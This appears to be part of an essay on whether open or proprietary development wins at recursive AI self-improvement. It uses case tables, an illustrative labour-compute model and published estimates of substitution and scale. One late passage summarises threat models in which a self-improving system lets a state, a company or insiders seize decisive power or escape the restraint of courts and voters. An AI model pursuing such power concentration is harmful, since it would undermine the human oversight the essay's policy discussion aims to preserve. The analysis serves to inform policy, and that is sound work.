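| Darwin Gödel Machine, 2025 | The scaffold, by the agent and outsiders; the models, by their owners | Public and private grants | Yes, and others built on it | Anthropic and OpenAI, through fees | Open code, rented models |
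| AlphaEvolve and its copies, 2025 | Google's systems, by Google; the copies, by anyone | Google, and the users of the copies | The method yes, most of the savings no | Google | Closed, with open copies within days |
| autoresearch, 2026 | Everything except a rented agent, by anyone | Whoever ran it | Yes, though results varied with hardware | Its users and the sellers of agents | Open |
| Research at OpenAI and Anthropic, 2026 | Models and training code, by staff and their agents | Investors and customers | Only through leaks, papers or rediscovery | The two companies | Closed |
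| Open-weight models, 2023–2026 | The weights, by anyone; the original training, by the developer | Developers such as Meta and Moonshot | The weights yes, the methods sometimes | Developers, hosts, and sellers of chips and cloud computing | Partly open |

Freedom to modify usually covered the code but not the model. Outsiders could rewrite the Darwin Gödel Machine's search or autoresearch's training file, but most of them rented the model that proposed the changes. The models' owners therefore earned money from open projects as well as from their own products. In a September 2026 message about its business, OpenAI used its researchers' heavy reliance on agents as an example of work that customers would find worth paying for.

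Outsiders could easily copy a gain that consisted of an idea or a piece of code, but found it much harder to copy one that depended on a particular data centre, a private model or years of internal records. For example, a working copy of AlphaEvolve's search appeared within a week, but Google's scheduling rule was little use to anyone without a similar data centre.

There are exceptions. OpenAI chose closed development because the work looked too expensive for donors to fund, while the Singularity Institute did so because a small team seemed able to afford it. Moonshot was short of chips but still published a compute multiplier. OpenCog had sponsors and full freedom to modify, but neither helped much when the field chose a different design. Eight cases are also too few for a statistical conclusion, and they overlap. The Darwin Gödel Machine ran on models from two of the companies in the table,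 and autoresearch's creator went to work for one of them.

### A model with two inputs

A simple model shows when people can make up for missing compute. The figures are an illustration, not data. Let Y be the number of improvements a project finds in a year, L its research labour and C its compute, all in arbitrary units. Economists often combine two inputs like this:

Y = [aLʳ + (1 − a)Cʳ]^(1/r)

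The weight a sets how much labour counts relative to compute, and r sets how well one replaces the other. If r is 1, a project can swap one for the other freely. If r is well below zero, the scarcer input limits progress and more of the other hardly helps. Published studies usually report the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − r). Labour and compute are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1.

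Suppose a is 0.5. An open project has many contributors and little hardware, so L = 100 and C = 1. A closed project has L = 10 and C = 100. At r = 0.5, the closed project makes 43 improvements and the open project makes 30. At r = −1, the closed project makes 18 and the open project makes 2.

The 2005 essay's forecast could come true if r = 0.5. If openness attracted four times as many contributors, the open project would then produce 110 improvements and easily pass the closed one. If r = −1, the same increase would raise the open project's output only from 1.98 to 1.995, and no number of contributors could raise it above 2.

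The closed project can also use compute to run agents that do some of the researchers' work. If one unit of compute supplies one unit of labour, moving 45 units from experiments to agents gives the closed project 55 units of each input, and Y is 55 for any value of r. The open project already has plenty of labour, so it should move compute to agents only if one unit supplies more than (L/C)^(1−r) units of labour. That threshold is 10 at r = 0.5 and 10,000 at r = −1. Agents therefore help most where people are scarce, and they weaken the open project's main advantage, its large number of contributors.

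The last change lets the closed project use every open improvement while publishing none of its own. The table assumes that all improvements are different and equally useful. The totals come from unrounded figures.

| Situation | Closed and open at r = 0.5 | Closed and open at r = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting position | 43 and 30 | 18 and 2 |
| Closed project also runs agents | 55 and 30 | 55 and 2 |
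| Closed project absorbs open work, without agents | 74 and 30 | 20 and 2 |
| Closed project does both | 85 and 30 | 57 and 2 |

A closed project that absorbs all of the open project's improvements and adds some of its own stays ahead, however many people join the open project. With 400 units of labour at r = 0.5, the open project finds 110 improvements a year, but the closed project can use those and its own 43, for a total of 154. Real companies absorb less, because their staff have to find, test and adapt outside work, and some of it duplicates what they already have.

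The model also treats labour as a single quantity, so enough beginners can replace any expert. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Similarly, running more copies of an AI agent doesn't help with tasks that the agent can't do at all.

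Tadepalli's own model therefore separates the share of research tasks that AI can perform, α, from the amount of AI labour each unit of compute supplies. If people must do the remaining tasks, even unlimited AI labour can multiply research output by no more than (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ)), where σ now measures how well one research task can replace another. With the paper's σ of 0.61, the limit is about sixfold when AI can do half the tasks and about 370-fold when it can do 90% of them. A company with a slightly better private model may therefore gain much more from its compute than an open project with an older one.

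### Estimates of substitution

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives the first estimate of σ for frontier AI research. It uses 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from various years between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period. If laboratories responded by using far more compute per employee, compute and researchers are probably good substitutes. This method gave an estimate of 2.58 for σ.

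But a larger frontier model may also need larger experiments. In a second version, Whitfill and Wu replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory could run. The estimate fell to −0.10, which is impossible under the theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

We can't tell from the data which version is right. Whitfill and Wu assume that research compute is one-third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. If the true ratio is different but constant, the estimates would change little. If it varied, both could be wrong, and the second could be badly wrong because it effectively assumes that the number of frontier experiments never changed. The first result is also sensitive to the choice of data and method.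 It falls to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, when only data from 2020 onwards are used, and to 0.89 when compute prices are calculated differently. Whitfill and Wu describe their robustness checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 indicates complements rather than substitutes.

*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a blog post by the researcher Tom Davidson, quotes Epoch AI's suggestion that AI research might resemble American manufacturing, where one study put σ for labour and capital at 0.7. However, factories are only loosely comparable to laboratories. The next table puts each estimate into the illustrative model, with the original inputs and no agents or absorption.

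| Estimate | σ | r | Closed and open output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and Wu, raw compute | 2.58 | 0.61 | 46 and 35 |
| Whitfill and Wu, raw compute with other prices | 0.89 | −0.12 | 29 and 7 |
| US manufacturing | 0.7 | −0.43 | 24 and 4 |
| Whitfill and Wu, near-frontier experiments | About 0 | Minus infinity | 10 and 1 |

The closed project's lead ranges from 1.3 to 10 times, depending on the estimate. The last row is the roughest because it treats C as a count of experiments.

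Some researchers doubt that a fixed σ well below 1 can describe AI research. Compute has grown by many orders of magnitude, while the number of researchers has grown far less. If the two were strong complements, laboratories should by now be spending nearly all their money on researchers, the scarce input, but they aren't. The counterargument is that larger models made experiments scarce again, which is the idea behind Whitfill and Wu's second version.

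Two reviews from September 2026 do not settle the question. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call the Whitfill–Wu findings inconclusive. They would prefer an experiment in which a laboratory randomly varied its teams' labour and compute, or at least a survey of managers on how much faster they would progress with twice as much of either. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, also find the evidence mixed. Researchers may learn little about very large models from experiments on small ones, but they can already extrapolate some results from very small scales, and better extrapolation methods would reduce the need for compute.

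Spending at OpenAI gives more direct evidence that companies now use compute for AI labour. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. In November, OpenAI began to report the use of agents relative to the cost of human labour. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help, and that the researchers who used them most were running up $23,000 a day in agent costs. The agents still failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs models. A laboratory would hardly spend so much on agents if extra labour were useless without extra experiments, so σ is probably not zero for all its work. However, much of that labour goes into writing code and watching training runs, which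 support the experiments rather than replace them.

Cunningham and colleagues also estimate whether AI labour is yet productive enough to keep progress accelerating without more people or hardware. On their reading of the data, a 1% gain in training efficiency raises a model's capability by about 6.5% on their scale, and progress in efficiency has roughly kept pace with research effort. For progress to accelerate, each one-point rise on Epoch AI's capability index must then make AI research at least 15% more productive (1 ÷ 6.5 ≈ 0.15). Reports from AI engineers suggest about 9%, though that figure is rising. The calculation is rough, partly because outsiders don't know how the companies divide their research budgets. If the calculation is right, a laboratory can't yet rely on its own agents to keep accelerating and still needs more compute from outside.

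Tadepalli is more optimistic about acceleration, which occurred in 49% of simulations using plausible values. The calculation leaves out the compute needed for experiments, so it can't show whether a shortage of experiments would stop the process. The largest uncertainty in the calculation is how fast developers are improving efficiency, for which existing estimates differ by a factor of ten.

### Whether the same idea is worth more at a larger scale

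AlphaEvolve showed that a 1% saving is worth more money to an owner with more computing power. The percentage saved may also grow with the scale of the training run. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small language models with and without the main inventions of the past decade. They compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network, at sizes from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters.

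The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly easy level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. If that trend continued up to the compute budgets of 2023, the transformer's advantage would be several hundred times. Most of the other inventions each gave less than a twofold gain, which was roughly the same at every size the researchers tried. The researchers estimate that progress from 2012 to 2023 made training about 3,360 times as efficient for the largest developers, but perhaps only 20 times as efficient for someone with a very small budget. The transformer and a better balance between model size and training text, whose benefits both grow with scale, account for 88% of the larger figure on a logarithmic scale.

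The experiment's main weakness is its long extrapolation, from models with at most 29 million parameters to the largest models of 2023. A small error in the slope for LSTMs would change the multiplier considerably. Gundlach and colleagues also did not test improvements in data or reinforcement learning. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), an earlier statistical study, fitted several equations to published results and estimated that gains of this kind were negligible. It covered far more real models, but in historical data newer methods and larger budgets arrive together, so their effects are hard to separate. The experiment compared the methods directly, which makes it stronger evidence that scale matters, but not stronger evidence of how much it matters.

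If Gundlach and colleagues are right, publishing a method doesn't benefit everyone equally. Google published the transformer in 2017, and the developers with the most compute gained the most from it. A small project might reject a valuable idea, since some methods could look useless or harmful in a small test and help only at a scale the project can't reach.

Data on finished models show a similar pattern. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used each model's training compute, release date and developer to explain its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. At the frontier, compute explained 80% to 90% of performance. Training compute for the top model grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period, while the techniques that developers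 shared increased effective compute only 7.5-fold.

Smaller models depended much more on technique. Among the major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest fixed score fell by a factor of 50, and private and shared methods contributed about equally. With small developers included, it fell nearly 8,000-fold. But some small models learn from the answers of larger ones, and their training compute doesn't include the compute used for the larger models. The study also relies mainly on one test and ends before agents did much of the research, so it can't measure the private multipliers that Anthropic described to investors in late 2026.

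### Whether small budgets eventually catch up

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) gives theoretical support to the 2005 essay, arguing that diminishing returns will eventually bring models with small budgets close to the best ones. A developer that spends the same amount every year still benefits from better chips and published methods. The leader's larger budget buys less and less additional performance, so its lead shrinks.

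A year later, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), including all three proponents of the original argument, showed in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that this conclusion depends on how one measures performance. If a measure has a maximum, such as 100% on a fixed test, both developers approach it and the gap closes. The gap may last or grow indefinitely on a measure with no maximum, such as the length of task an agent can complete.

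Both can be true of the same two models. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute. Suppose a frontier developer has that advantage over a small developer, and its model makes a mistake on 5% of steps while the small developer's makes one on 10%. If both error rates later fall tenfold, to 0.5% and 1%, the gap in accuracy shrinks from 5 percentage points to 0.5. But the number of steps in a row that each model has an even chance of completing without a mistake rises from about 14 to 138 for the frontier developer's model and from about 7 to 69 for the small developer's, so the gap in steps grows from 7 to 69.

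For many uses, small developers will probably come close enough to large ones. A model that summarises documents correctly 99% of the time is nearly as useful as one that is correct 99.5% of the time. Small differences seem to matter more for self-improvement, because a research project is a long chain of steps and there is no obvious limit to how good the next system can be.

The evidence on substitution doesn't support a single value of r. For work on scaffolds and small programs, where tests need little compute, r is probably positive, and groups with modest budgets did improve the Darwin Gödel Machine quickly. For training frontier models, a negative r fits better, because developers have to test changes at a large scale and the most valuable ones may work only at that scale. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates might reflect this difference, but the data are too weak to prove it.

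### The three claims of the 2005 essay

The first claim was that better tools would make each improvement cheaper, and that companies would therefore lose the advantage of their resources. The first half has held up well. Running an experiment on a small language model now costs cents, and an agent writes the code. But some improvements get harder to find as the easy ones run out, as happened in the longer autoresearch runs. Cunningham and colleagues point out that some parts of a system have limited room for improvement. If a kernel already uses a chip at 50% efficiency, for example, no tool can make it more than twice as fast.

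Cheaper improvements have not yet closed the gap between open models and the frontier, which did not shrink steadily between 2024 and 2026. Costs fell for companies as well as open projects, and companies used the savings to run larger experiments. Companies can also now buy compute to do work that volunteers used to do for open projects for free. Lower costs have made more difference below the frontier, where a small developer can now match an older frontier model for a tiny fraction of its original cost.

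The second claim is that owners restrict modification and lose by it, but the cases confirm only that they restrict it. The clearest example of a loss is EURISKO, which nobody improved for decades while Douglas Lenat kept the code to himself. But Lenat had moved on to another project, whereas a company with thousands of staff and agents can keep modifying its software without outside help. OpenAI's restrictions in 2026, imposed mainly for safety reasons, did delay some of its work. Mertens and colleagues found that the same company could train two models whose compute efficiency differed more than fortyfold. This might mean that companies fail to apply their best methods everywhere, which would fit the essay's argument about firms with a product range to protect, but the models could equally have been specialised or experimental.

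Companies that stop outsiders from modifying their software must miss some useful ideas. Nobody has measured how many, and the restrictions haven't stopped closed laboratories from leading. Mertens and colleagues' results suggest that, at least until early 2025, the leaders owed their position more to compute than to secret techniques, so an open project that had their techniques but not their compute would still have been far behind.

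Open projects gain from sharing, but the companies gain more, contrary to the third claim. Outsiders improved the Darwin Gödel Machine, rebuilt AlphaEvolve and made thousands of copies of autoresearch. The companies could use all of this work without contributing anything back, and they could test it at larger scales.

Open projects also pooled their work less effectively than hoped in the essay. *The Open Source Singularity* attributed part of the problem to clashing names in software, which force projects to keep central control. It proposed identifying each component by a cryptographic code, so that anyone could combine parts without a coordinator. Autoresearch users, by contrast, could easily combine their code but could not compare their scores. Sharing results requires a common evaluator and the compute to run it, as well as permission to copy.

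These cases count against the forecast for frontier systems but partly support it elsewhere. Freedom to modify helped most when testing took few resources and the necessary model was already available, while resources mattered most when someone had to train that model. The side with more resources could also modify nearly everything the other side published, although the essay treated resources and freedom to modify as opposing sides of a contest.

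### Whether legal and economic conditions stayed stable

The forecast assumed that law and economics would remain much as they were in 2005 until a singularity occurred. Several features did last. Copyright still gives the owner control by default and provides no payment for writing open code. Companies can still keep their methods secret, and ordinary copyleft licenses still don't require them to release changes they use only privately. These features helped proprietary development in 2005 and help it more now, because so much of the value lies in software that never leaves a company's own machines.

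The economics changed much more. In 2005 the essay could assume that anyone with a computer and broadband would be able to use the best open software. Chan and colleagues write that frontier companies are now investing more, as a share of the American economy, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. Cunningham and colleagues note that the laboratories fund most of their spending from outside investment rather than revenue. Investors who expect self-improvement can therefore fund the compute that makes it more likely, while an open project with no shares to sell cannot raise money this way. However, companies also began to give away the weights of models that were expensive to train, which the essay did not foresee.

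The law has changed too. Contracts now forbid many customers to use a model's output to build a competitor, and a machine-written program may have no copyright under American law. Europe and California impose duties on developers of large models, and American export controls limit who can buy the best chips. The essay expressed doubt that voters would understand the subject in time for governments to act. Governments did act, but they regulated the largest models instead of paying open developers for useful work, which was the essay's hope.

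A strong self-improving system would probably upset the remaining conditions, perhaps before it became very strong. Chan and colleagues, who include OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, describe several ways this could happen. A state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, and rivals might threaten or attack it before it did. People with secret access to a powerful system could use it to persuade key officials. If machines ran important government functions, someone trying to seize power would need fewer people to cooperate. Courts, competitors and voters could not restrain a company that was able to vastly outthink them.

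The essay's own reasoning supports the same conclusion. It predicted that a proprietary singularity would give one company enormous wealth and power, and such a company would almost certainly influence the laws that governed it. This doesn't contradict the essay's assumption of stability, which formally ended at the singularity, but that cutoff works only if the change is sudden. If self-improvement builds up over several years, governments and companies have time to react while the contest is still undecided.

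In September 2026, OpenAI said the law should require it and other companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. It also acknowledged that it did not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider mandatory reports on how much research AI is doing and how companies divide their spending between people, experiments and agents.

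Such rules could favour either side. A ban on releasing the weights of dangerous models would hurt open developers most. Requiring developers to publish training methods would help them, but Chan and colleagues propose reports to governments and auditors, which would reveal the pace of progress without giving outsiders the means to match it. A public computing cluster would address the shortage of computing power, which was the shortage that mattered most in these cases. The forecast will hold only if political decisions like these stay roughly neutral between open and closed development at the time when both sides, and several governments, have the most to gain from changing them.
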